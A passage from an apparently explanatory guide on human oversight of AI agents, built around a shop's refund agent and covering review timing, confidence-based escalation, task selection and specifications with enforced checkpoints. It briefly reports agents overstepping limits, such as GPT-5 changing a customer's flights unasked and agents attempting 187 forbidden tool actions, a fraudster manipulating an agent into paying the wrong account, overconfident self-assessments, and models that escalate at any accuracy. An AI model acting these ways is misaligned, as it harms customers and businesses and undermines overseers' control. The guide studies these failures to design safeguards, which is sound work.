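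Sometimes a team has no estimate because nobody has imagined the case. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that sees the need for human approval only after its agent has processed a four-figure refund.

### Timing reviews of a long piece of work

The rule treats items as separate, which works for refunds. But suppose the shop asks an agent to write a twelve-part returns guide, and the domain expert has time to read the draft three times. A misunderstanding in part two may spread to all the later parts, so the expert has to decide when to read the draft as well as whether to.

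Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model this choice. An agent produces a piece of work in T steps, and a person reviews the draft after K of them, at steps s₁ to s_K. The person knows what each step should contain, but the agent has only a partial description and makes its best guess. The best schedule minimises

J = Σ E[(wₜ − zₜ)²] + Σ c(sₖ)

Here wₜ is the final version of step t, zₜ is what the person wanted there, and E denotes an average over the possible cases. The first sum, over all T steps, is the error left in the finished work. The second, over the K reviews, is their cost. The model makes five assumptions:

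- What the person wants at a later step does not depend on what the agent has drafted since the last review.
- The expected error r steps after a review is ρ(r), whichever review it was.
- A review and the revision that follows cut the error in the newly covered steps to a fixed fraction κ of its former size.
- ρ(r) grows with r, because the agent drifts from what the person wants.
- The cost c(s) grows with s, because later drafts take longer to read.

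They conclude that in the best schedule the gaps between reviews never get shorter as the work goes on, counting the run-up to the first review as a gap. Suppose a schedule has a gap of four steps followed by a gap of two, each ending in a review. Swapping the gaps leaves the total error unchanged, because each gap's contribution depends only on its length. The review between them now happens two steps earlier, so it takes less effort, and the other reviews don't move. Any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one can therefore be improved. The argument doesn't cover the stretch after the last review, where nobody corrects the errors.

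For the returns guide, suppose the error starts at 1, grows by 1 with each unreviewed step, and restarts at 1 after a review. Each review halves the errors since the previous one and takes as many units of attention as its step number. With reviews after steps 2, 5 and 9, the errors before halving are 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, then 1, 2, 3 and 4. These total 19, or 9.5 after halving. The last three steps are not reviewed, so they add 1, 2 and 3 in full, bringing the total error to 15.5. The reviews take 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 units of attention.

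| Reviews after steps | Gaps | Remaining error | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9 | 4, 3, 2 | 15.5 | 20 | 35.5 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 2, 3, 4 | 15.5 | 16 | 31.5 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 17 | 14 | 31 |

The schedules in the first and third rows have the same gaps in opposite orders, so they leave the same error and differ only in cost. Reviewing after steps 1, 4 and 9 gives the lowest total of any three-review schedule. Reviewing every third step raises the total by about 6 per cent, a small loss for a team that finds that schedule easier to keep.

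### Experiments on literature reviews and web pages

Luo and Ding tested five review schedules, and no review, on two ten-step tasks. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine-learning papers in one task and built 10 web pages in the other. Language models played the human reviewer, with access to the original section or the full design brief, and also scored the results from 1 to 10. Luo and Ding measured review effort by the amount of draft text read for the papers and by the sum of the step numbers for the web pages.

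| Reviews after steps | Papers: quality | Papers: cost | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review was much better than none, and leaving all three until late was expensive. On the web pages, the late reviews also produced worse work than three of the other four schedules. The experiments provide less evidence about the order of the gaps. Four of the five schedules satisfy the principle, including the roughly even one, whose gaps are 2, 3 and 3. The only schedule that breaks it also has no review until step 7, so its poor results may come from the late start.

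The papers' quality scores differ by at most 0.20 across the five schedules, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, so the differences could be due to chance. The reviewers were also language models, which don't get tired or bored.

### When the principle fails

If every review takes the same effort, there is no longer a reason to bunch reviews early. The first three schedules in the returns-guide table then differ only in their remaining error, and even spacing has the least, at 15 against 15.5. Moving its last review from step 9 to step 10 lowers the error to 14. Luo and Ding prove that, when review effort is ignored, the gaps before reviews in the best schedule differ by at most one step.

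A review takes about the same effort at any step when the reviewer runs a fixed set of tests. Timing also has little effect on total effort when a tool shows only what has changed since the last review. If the expert reads each part of the guide once, a review at step 9 brings the total to nine parts, regardless of when the earlier reviews took place. In the model, later reviews take more effort because the expert is assumed to reread the whole draft each time, but the model leaves out the benefit of finding errors in old parts on a second reading. A tool that shows changes clearly therefore weakens the case for early reviews, unless later parts change the meaning of earlier ones.

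The model also gives every step equal weight. Suppose step 12 publishes the guide to customers, and an error there matters ten times as much. With reviews after steps 1, 4 and 9, the total rises from 31 to 58, because step 12 comes three steps after the last review. Reviews after steps 1, 5 and 11 lower the total to 43. The gaps between reviews still lengthen, but the last review now comes just before publication. A review after step 12 would be too late if the shop cannot withdraw what customers have already relied on. If the dangerous step is in the middle, the exchange argument no longer holds, because swapping two gaps changes how long the agent has been working without review when it reaches that step.

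Records of real failures support at least one early review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible two-thirds of the run later. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often an early check would have found nothing. The findings are still a good reason for the expert to use one review on the plan or the first part and another just before publication.

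### Confidence-based escalation

The easiest way to get p for each item is from the agent itself. In confidence-based escalation, the agent gives each result a confidence score, and the software accepts results that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Other risk scores can serve the same purpose. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer to let some code changes through without human review. Meta built it because AI had made code easier to write and review capacity had not kept up.

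An agent's confidence is calibrated if the results it is 90 per cent confident in turn out to be right 90 per cent of the time. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that proposed solutions to 100 programming tasks would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the solutions succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73 per cent when the actual rate was 35 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 per cent when it was 27 per cent. If a team used Gemini's average in the review-value rule, with a €10 mistake and a catch rate of 60 per cent, a review would appear to be worth €1.38. It is actually worth €4.68, so if each review costs €3, the team would skip reviews it should do.

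Besides good calibration, escalation needs good ranking, meaning that wrong results tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. If 98 per cent of refunds are right and the agent gives each one a confidence of 98 per cent, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which refunds to read. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about any constant prediction.

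Kaddour and colleagues show that a model's confidence can closely match its accuracy on average and still be a poor guide to which solutions are correct. They rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 percentage points to 1. This kind of rescaling does not change how the model ranks cases, however. Given one correct and one faulty solution, it would score the correct one higher only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

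A team needs calibrated scores if it uses them directly in the rule as probabilities. If it instead tests several thresholds on past cases and keeps one that gives acceptable results, the scores only need to rank cases well.

Either way, the team should set the escalation threshold itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, then let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy reached about 53 per cent and GPT-5-nano once it reached 91, while two other models tended to escalate at any accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 per cent, whereas ordinary software can apply a threshold correctly every time.

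### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

How well an agent ranks its own work can matter as much to the reviewers' workload as how often it is right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, which ask questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. READY, their method, looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen level of reliability:

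reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy after review

A confidence threshold was chosen for each system using half of the cases, then fixed and tested on the other half. A system qualified only if its lower 95 per cent confidence bound reached the target of 76 per cent.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, so a hospital with 1,000 audits would need 96 more reviews with GPT-5.4. The difference arose because Sonnet 5 was better at ranking its cases by how likely it was to be right. Among the half of the cases in which each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2 per cent. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality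 of this ranking.

The exact gap between the two is less certain than the general result. A system that reports only a few confidence levels offers few possible thresholds, so meeting the target may mean overshooting it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could qualify only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, yet it needed human review of 61.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.9 per cent for MiniMax M3. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9 per cent of cases, and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5 per cent.

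No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of reviewed cases would end up right, and calculated how far that figure could fall before each system failed to qualify. The minimum was 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. If half of the cases sent for review were wrong, clinicians would have to correct 80 per cent of the errors, without spoiling any right answers, to reach the assumed 90 per cent. If they caught 60 per cent of the errors, like the better operator at the shop, 80 per cent of reviewed cases would end up right, and GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail to qualify.

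## Task selection: deciding what to hand to an AI system

How much review an application needs depends heavily on the task its team chose to automate. Teams often make that choice without much thought. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners about AI projects their organisations had dropped or continued. Most described no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

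### Four questions about suitability

A task is suitable for an AI system if and only if the system can do it, people can check the result, someone can undo a mistake, and the organisation should automate the task at all.

The first version of the customer-support chatbot that Suksakul and colleagues followed was not capable enough, because it drew its answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from the way support staff actually solved problems. The task was otherwise suitable for an AI system, since staff could recognise a bad answer, a prototype's mistakes did no lasting damage, and the company had good reason to want faster replies. The developers rebuilt the chatbot around procedures that people had written for it.

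An Italian algorithm for transferring teachers between schools failed because nobody could evaluate its results, according to Chappidi and Singh. Software can match people to vacancies, and a ministry can reverse a transfer, but the people who built this system lacked the expertise to do it well, and the authorities eventually dropped it.

Some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to email 40,000 customers about a dangerous kettle. The agent writes well, an employee can check the message in a minute, and no customer minds who drafted it. But if the message names the wrong model, some customers will throw away a safe kettle and others will keep using the dangerous one, and a correction won't reach them all in time. The employee therefore has to check the email before it goes out.

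Some tasks should not be automated even if an AI system could do them well. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to assess an AI system that would watch pupils' faces, eyes and posture during exams and flag possible cheating. Even if the system worked perfectly and a teacher reviewed the footage before accusing anyone, the school would still be recording and analysing every pupil's face. All four teams in the study judged the idea high in risk and low in benefit.

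If an AI system isn't capable enough for a task, a team can wait for a better model or give the agent a narrower task. If the results are hard to check, the team can often make checking easier by requiring the agent to show its evidence. The objection to watching pupils' faces would still apply with a better model.

### From a vague aim to a measurable target

Problem formulation means turning a vague aim into a defined task with a measurable target. The shop wants to "handle refunds better", and the easiest figure to collect is the share of refund conversations that end without involving staff. This figure is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the shop cares about, because an agent could raise it by paying every claim or by frustrating customers until they gave up. A better target is the share of requests that the agent settles as an experienced support worker would under the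 returns policy, with wrong payments and wrong refusals counted separately.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows the harm a poor proxy can do. It examines a commercial algorithm that helped a large American hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted future medical costs. Costs are easy to measure and usually rise with illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

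The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against actual costs would not have revealed the bias. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme and could consult patients' records, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Most of the disparity disappeared when the researchers and the manufacturer tried a prediction target that took health into account as well as costs.

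A good proxy can also create problems elsewhere. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, suggest imagining that the tool performs perfectly on its target, then asking what new problems this would create. A developer at one public agency told them that managers had requested a model to find fraud in cases nobody suspected, but the developer realised that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

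Sometimes no usable target exists, and finding this out early saves a lot of work. Chappidi and Singh describe a team that wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuse. Reliable records of abuse were hard to get, and the alternatives were news reports or a list of vessels caught fishing illegally, which is a different offence. The team dropped the project while still defining the problem. The developers of an algorithm for predicting criminality also could not measure their target, but they abandoned the algorithm only after building it.

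### Levels of automation

A designer can automate only part of a task. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer can choose a separate level of automation for each function, on a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts on its own and ignores people. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects within a set time.

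The scale describes a team's options precisely, but the team also needs a way to choose among them. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend first considering how a given level would affect people, including their workload, alertness and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and what consequences its errors would have. Intermediate levels can be especially demanding. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that require the driver to take over on request, so the driver has to rely on the car while staying ready to take control.

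### Deliberation guides and impact assessments

Deliberation guides are sets of questions that a group discusses before deciding whether to build something. The Situate AI Guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on an agency's ability to look after the system. A facilitator picks the topics, invites people whose work or knowledge is relevant, and leads a workshop on a shorter list of questions. The participants don't have to agree. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the follow-up work and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report and invites comments.

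Kawakami and colleagues developed the guidebook with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Some frontline workers wanted to meet separately first because they would find it daunting to raise concerns in front of managers. The study shows what these people think a group should discuss, but did not test whether the guidebook leads to better decisions.

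Jung and colleagues tried a faster method with 15 professionals, who played employees of an invented education company. Each participant rated six ideas using 15 questions about whether people would want the system, whether the company could build and afford it, and whether it was ethical. Each team then placed the ideas on a grid of risk and benefit. The participants often disagreed, but every team reached a consensus. All four teams rejected systems for grading teachers and monitoring exams, and they generally favoured a career adviser and a programming tutor. However, the researchers had drawn on a database of AI incidents for the risky ideas, which may have made them easy to recognise. Nobody built any of the systems, so the study can't show whether the teams chose well.

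Evaluations of such tools often measure how useful they seem. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026), for example, 30 designers watched videos of a toolkit and rated it. A stronger test would compare the outcomes of projects whose teams used such a tool with those of similar projects whose teams did not.

An organisation with many proposals needs a quick first pass, known as triage. Teams using the worksheet in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) name a specific need, a measurable outcome and everyone affected, including people who never operate the system, such as loan applicants. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024) groups its questions about early proposals under value, technical feasibility, bias and ethics, and responsible use. A proposal that raises serious concerns can then go to a full impact assessment, a systematic search for the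 system's possible benefits and harms and for ways to reduce the harms.

AI can help teams with impact assessments, but perhaps least where they most need help. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people assessed a companion chatbot and a system for allocating donor kidneys, with or without AI assistance. AI assistance improved the quality of the chatbot assessments but made little difference to the kidney assessments, which required specialist knowledge. Participants used it more for grouping possible harms and planning remedies than for thinking of the harms.

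### Feasibility trials and worker surveys

A small trial is the most direct way to find out whether a system can do a task. The shop could take 200 past refund requests and have two experienced support workers separately decide how each should have ended. If they often disagree, the returns policy is too vague to judge an agent against, and the shop finds this out before writing any software. Once the workers have settled their differences, the engineer runs the agent on the same requests and compares its decisions with theirs.

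If the agent gets 190 of the 200 right, its accuracy is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 91 to 97. That is good enough to continue, but 200 requests are too few to rule out rare, dangerous mistakes. Even if the agent made none in the sample, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, or four or five a day at the shop's volume. A score of 120 out of 200 would be a clear reason to stop or to narrow the task. Two of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey lacked reliable correct answers for their data, but nobody ended their projects until the model-training stage. Labelling a sample at the start could have exposed the problem sooner.

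Surveys help in deciding whether to automate a task at all. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted an AI system to take over tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts which of these tasks agents could do. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers on average favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1 per cent.

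The tasks workers wanted to hand over correlated only weakly (0.17) with those experts thought agents could do. Shao and colleagues therefore sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that agents can do get a "green light" if workers want to hand them over and a "red light" if workers want to keep them. Tasks that workers want to hand over but agents can't yet do are research opportunities, and the rest have low priority. The study also used a five-level scale of human involvement, from an agent working alone to one that needs a person throughout. On 47.5 per cent of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

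The experts gave their ratings in early 2025, so many tasks will have changed zones since. Workers' wishes may last longer, but they are only one consideration. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over, and customers were not asked. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) also reports how pointless 202 workers rated their tasks. An organisation may do better to drop a pointless task than to automate it.

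### Is this the best place for human judgment?

The head of customer service's one decision about refunds affects about 110,000 of them a year, and an operator can check ten an hour. Everyone who later works on the application works from that decision. The engineer writes a prompt for the chosen task, the domain expert labels examples of it, and the release approver judges whether the agent does it well enough. Kawakami and colleagues report that teams often discuss the limits of their data only after investing in an idea, when they are more reluctant to consider alternatives.

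Their example of a late discovery is MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. The agency had used it for more than two years, affecting hundreds of thousands of people, before realising that over 90 per cent of its fraud flags were false. Most publicly recorded cases also come late. Of 91 dropped systems that Chappidi and Singh found in a database of AI incidents, 77 were already in use when they were dropped, and only about 5 per cent were still proposals.

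That database exaggerates the pattern, because journalists rarely hear about projects that organisations drop before launch. Practitioners described 17 projects that their organisations had dropped or, in their view, should have dropped. Development problems contributed in 14 of these cases and ethical concerns in only 3. Many of the problems arose before launch, so some organisations do stop projects in time.

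The main objection to relying on an early decision is that a team often can't know whether a task is suitable until it has built something. Jung and colleagues note that people proposing AI systems struggle to predict what they can deliver and what errors the system will make. The developers described by Suksakul and colleagues had consulted stakeholders about their requirements, but learned how far the manuals differed from daily practice only after a prototype failed.

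Task selection is also difficult because models improve, so a decision not to hand over a task can be right at first and wrong later. Chignell and colleagues suggest that a task typically passes through four stages as models improve. People first supervise the model, then work with it as a partner. In the third stage, a "zone of uncertainty", it is unclear whether the person or the model is better. In the fourth, the model can work mostly alone. Granting autonomy too early makes results worse, and so does withholding it from a model that has become better than the people. Chignell and colleagues recommend demanding strong evidence before granting autonomy, but warn that experts tend to overrate their own judgment. An experienced support worker should therefore help define the test but shouldn't be the only judge of whether the agent has passed.

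These objections apply mainly to capability. A new model may read photographs of broken kettles far better than the last one, but that improvement can't retrieve money from a fraudster's card and doesn't affect whether a school should film its pupils. A better model can also make checking harder if its remaining errors are rarer and more convincing. The early decision therefore deserves the most care where it concerns irreversible harm or whether to automate at all. For capability, a small trial and a provisional answer are usually better than a long debate.

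### Dividing up the refund agent

"Handling refunds" combines at least three tasks, and they don't get the same answers.

| | Answering questions | Recommending a refund | Paying a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do it? | Yes, where the help pages cover the question | Yes, in 95 per cent of trial cases | Yes, if its decision is right |
| Can people check it? | Yes, against the help pages | Yes, if they see the whole order and any photographs | Yes, but only after the payment unless the software holds it |
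| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, with a second message | Yes, because no money has moved | Store credit, yes; card payments, rarely |
| Should the shop automate it? | Yes, if customers can still reach a person | Yes, if staff keep settling some cases themselves | Small payments only |

The shop should let the agent answer questions on its own, except those about safety. If a customer asks whether a cracked kettle is safe to use, the agent should pass the question to staff, because a correction to a wrong answer may come too late.

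The agent should prepare a recommendation for refunds above €50, which already need staff approval. For refunds above €200, the operator should decide before seeing the recommendation, to avoid anchoring on it.

The shop can keep its €50 limit for payments without approval. If the agent wrongly paid 6 of the 200 trial requests, the true error rate could be as high as 6.4 per cent. Even at that rate, by the review-value rule, an operator who catches 60 per cent of the errors would save at most €1.92 per check, which is less than the €3 each check costs. The calculation covers only ordinary errors, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total payments in case fraudsters find a weakness.

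Refusing a refund is a separate task that the shop could easily overlook. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer may give up without complaining, and nobody at the shop will learn of the mistake. The agent should therefore pass every refusal to a person, at least until the shop can check a sample of them.

### Missing tools

Organisations have many forms for approving AI projects but few for recording why they rejected one. Chappidi and Singh found that existing guides rarely present dropping a project as an acceptable outcome, and that dropped systems tend to come back. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Many of the surveyed practitioners expected their organisations to revisit dropped projects, given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth", though neither would show whether the original problem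 had gone away.

Chappidi and Singh want tools that encourage organisations to record and update the conditions for reopening a project. For the shop, a useful record would list the rejected use, the suitability question it failed, the evidence, the person who decided, and the event that should prompt another review. Suppose the shop refuses to let the agent judge breakages from photographs alone because the agent got 30 of 200 trial cases wrong. The engineer can save the trial cases and rerun them whenever the supplier releases a new model. Software could automate this and alert the head of customer service if the errors fell below an agreed number. The shop would need to replace the saved cases from time to time as products and fraud change.

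Other decisions not to hand a task to AI should be reconsidered for different reasons. If the shop rejected automatic card refunds because it couldn't get the money back, it should reconsider when its payment provider allows a 24-hour hold. If the head of customer service decided that customers should hear a refusal from a person, a better test score is no reason to reconsider, though a change in what customers want might be.

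## Design: writing down what the system should do and where people can intervene

The head of customer service has decided that the agent will answer questions, recommend refunds and pay small ones. The engineer now needs to know what the agent should do when a customer reports two broken items from one order, or sends a photograph too dark to make out. If nobody at the shop writes down the answers, the model will have to guess each time such a case comes up.

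### Specification, policy, prompt and test

A specification is a written record of what an application must do, what it must not do and where people can intervene. It overlaps with three other things a team writes.

The shop's returns policy was written for customers and staff long before the shop had an agent. It covers when a customer is owed money, but not which refunds the agent may pay on its own. The prompt should contain only part of the specification, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. A €50 refund limit, for example, is more reliable if the payment tool rejects any larger amount. Tests check whether the application meets a requirement, for instance by sending it a dark photograph to see whether it asks for another.

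Some requirements are too vague to test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a claim prompt-testable if someone can write prompts whose responses provide evidence about it. "The agent passes questions about safety to staff" is prompt-testable, but "The agent treats customers fairly" is too vague until the shop decides what counts as unfair. "The stop button halts all payments" is also a good requirement, but the engineer has to test it by pressing the button instead of writing prompts.

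### Why written instructions leave gaps

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several inconsistent behaviours would all be valid. They wrote prompts for three tasks, stating only some of 20 plausible requirements for each task. In 41 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. It did so for 71 per cent of requirements about format, but for only 23 per cent of those that apply in particular situations, as most of a refund agent's rules do.

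A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement today may stop doing so after an update. Large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One minor update made GPT-4o 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support information when the prompt didn't ask for it.

However, putting every requirement in the prompt can make models less reliable at meeting them. Models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one stated, but GPT-4o averaged 85 per cent when the prompt stated 19. These were 2024 models, and current ones probably cope better with long lists. Even so, Yang and colleagues give good reasons to keep the full list outside the prompt. The engineer can check every requirement whenever the model changes, and include in the prompt only those the current model doesn't meet without being told.

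Other gaps come from the policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Under one airline clause, if a customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel their booking, the agent can offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 interpreted this to mean that customers who keep their booking get nothing, while Mistral Large 3 sometimes gave them certificates. In one run, GPT-5 changed a customer's flights because it treated the change as a requirement for issuing a certificate.

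People also disagree about this clause. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the link between compensation and changing the booking as a mistake, and would compensate eligible customers either way. Cao's proposed repair would compensate them only if they change or cancel the booking. The benchmark's maintainers originally marked payment as correct in two tasks, then reversed both answers. An engineer who changed this clause without telling anyone would be setting the airline's compensation policy.

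The same problem occurs outside airlines. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

### What experts know but do not write down

The shop's experienced support worker could supply many of these missing details, but may not think to mention them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this difficulty as "we can know more than we can tell".

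Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared two ways of capturing such knowledge. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors to write a three-step guide to responding to pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's response, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking into a second guide. They gave novices one of the guides, or none, and compared their responses with an expert's on a ten-point scale. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the guide drawn from conversations scored about the same as the experts.

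GPT-4o also did the scoring, although its ratings were checked against those of experienced tutors. The responses were clearly more caring than with the interview-based guide, but not clearly more useful. The shop could still copy the method with little effort. A model could draft rules from a few hundred refunds that the support worker has settled, and the worker could strike out the wrong ones, which is often easier than listing everything one knows.

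Suksakul and colleagues at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok describe a team that ran into requirements no one had stated. Two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot for a software company each wrote a retrospective diary of the project, from gathering requirements to an internal trial. They reviewed each other's diaries, and a researcher outside the daily work checked both against project records. The study also interviewed eight people from universities and industry, each with at least three years' relevant experience.

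The first prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searched the company's manuals and gave the model relevant passages to answer from. It failed because the manuals didn't match frontline practice. In the redesign, the software identifies the customer's topic, asks about anything unclear, collects the necessary details and selects a troubleshooting procedure written by people. A language model still helps classify the problem and extract the details, but it no longer works out the procedure from a manual.

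The team also built a web interface where support staff could edit topics, specify which details the chatbot must collect, log unresolved queries and see which subjects it didn't cover. The people who knew the work could therefore change part of the specification without waiting for an engineer.

The researchers coded the diaries and interviews and grouped the results into four themes:

- AI governance and human authority: people negotiated who could decide what, often going beyond their formal roles.
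- Human-in-the-loop iterative refinement: teams revised designs when expert judgment contradicted the automated scores.
- AI system lifecycle and operational constraints: budgets, staffing and deadlines limited what teams could build and check.
- Human-AI team collaboration and coordination: people with different expertise had to agree on what counted as good performance.

The people who built the chatbot wrote the diaries, and the researchers found interviewees through their own networks. The paper names the accuracy measures the team tracked but gives no results for either version, so readers can't tell how much the redesign helped. The themes are also too general for another team to use in deciding what to build, and the researchers leave a practical framework to future work. The web interface is the most reusable part of the study.

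### Building in places to intervene

An operator can cancel a payment only if the software holds it for a while, and can investigate one only if the software kept a record. Delays and records are much easier to include at the start than to add to a running service.

| Design choice | At the shop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The payment tool refunds only the card or account that paid for the order | A fraudster persuades the agent to pay someone else |
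| Drafts before commitment | The agent fills in a refund form, which separate software checks and submits | The operator reviews money that has already gone |
| Undo | Card refunds leave the next morning | Staff must ask customers to return money |
| Checkpoints | Large refunds wait for an operator | Review depends on the agent deciding to ask |
| Stop control | One button holds every payment and passes open conversations to staff | Staff close conversations one by one while payments continue |
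| Readable logs | Each entry gives the request, the evidence, the rule applied and the approver | Only the engineer can tell what happened |

A customer can sometimes check a draft too. The airline policy reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) requires the agent to list the details of a booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This protects the customer from misunderstandings but doesn't protect the business from a dishonest customer.

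Checks in the tools can also make an ambiguous rule harmless. In the benchmark that Cao studied, the shop's policy had two loopholes, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks because the tools blocked further changes once an order had been modified. The airline's tools did not check whether customers were eligible for cancellation or compensation, and loopholes affected 7 of its 50 tasks. The airline's rules were also more complicated, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the tools.

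A declarative application specification puts permissions and checkpoints in a file that software reads and enforces. "Declarative" means that the file states what is allowed and leaves the program that runs the agent to work out how to enforce it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose such a format for whole applications. A simplified version for the refund agent might look like this:

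```
agent: refund_agent
tools: [search_help, look_up_order, pay_refund, pass_to_staff]
checkpoints:
  - before: pay_refund
    when: amount_eur > 50
    reviewer: operator
    show: [messages, photographs, whole_order, past_refunds]
  - requested_by: refund_agent
limits:
  unapproved_refunds_per_day_eur: 8000
```

Suppose the agent requests a refund of €120. A layer of software between the agent and its tools compares the request with the file and finds that it needs approval. The software pauses the agent, shows the operator the four listed items, records the decision, and then either makes the payment or tells the agent that the operator refused. The agent can't skip this step by misreading its prompt, because it has no other route to the payment tool. The second checkpoint lets the agent ask for help when it is unsure. The layer can allow, block or escalate a request, or alter it, for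 example by removing a home address from an outgoing message.

Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it on three applications. In 75 of the runs, they showed every agent tools it had no permission to use. The agents attempted 187 forbidden actions, and the software stopped them all. A script approved every request for human review, so the tests show that the software can pause an agent and record a decision, but not how well people decide. A permitted action can also be wrong. For example, the file above would let the agent refund a €40 kettle that was never broken.

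There is no widely adopted standard yet for pausing an agent for human review, covering what the reviewer sees, how the software records the answer and how the agent resumes. Each team has to design its own.

### A specification for the refund agent

The shop's first draft fits on half a page.

1. The agent answers questions about orders and returns from the help pages. It passes questions about safety to staff.
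2. It refunds any item that arrived broken if the customer reports it within 30 days of delivery and sends a clear photograph.
3. If the courier's record shows a delivery that the customer denies, the agent passes the case to staff.
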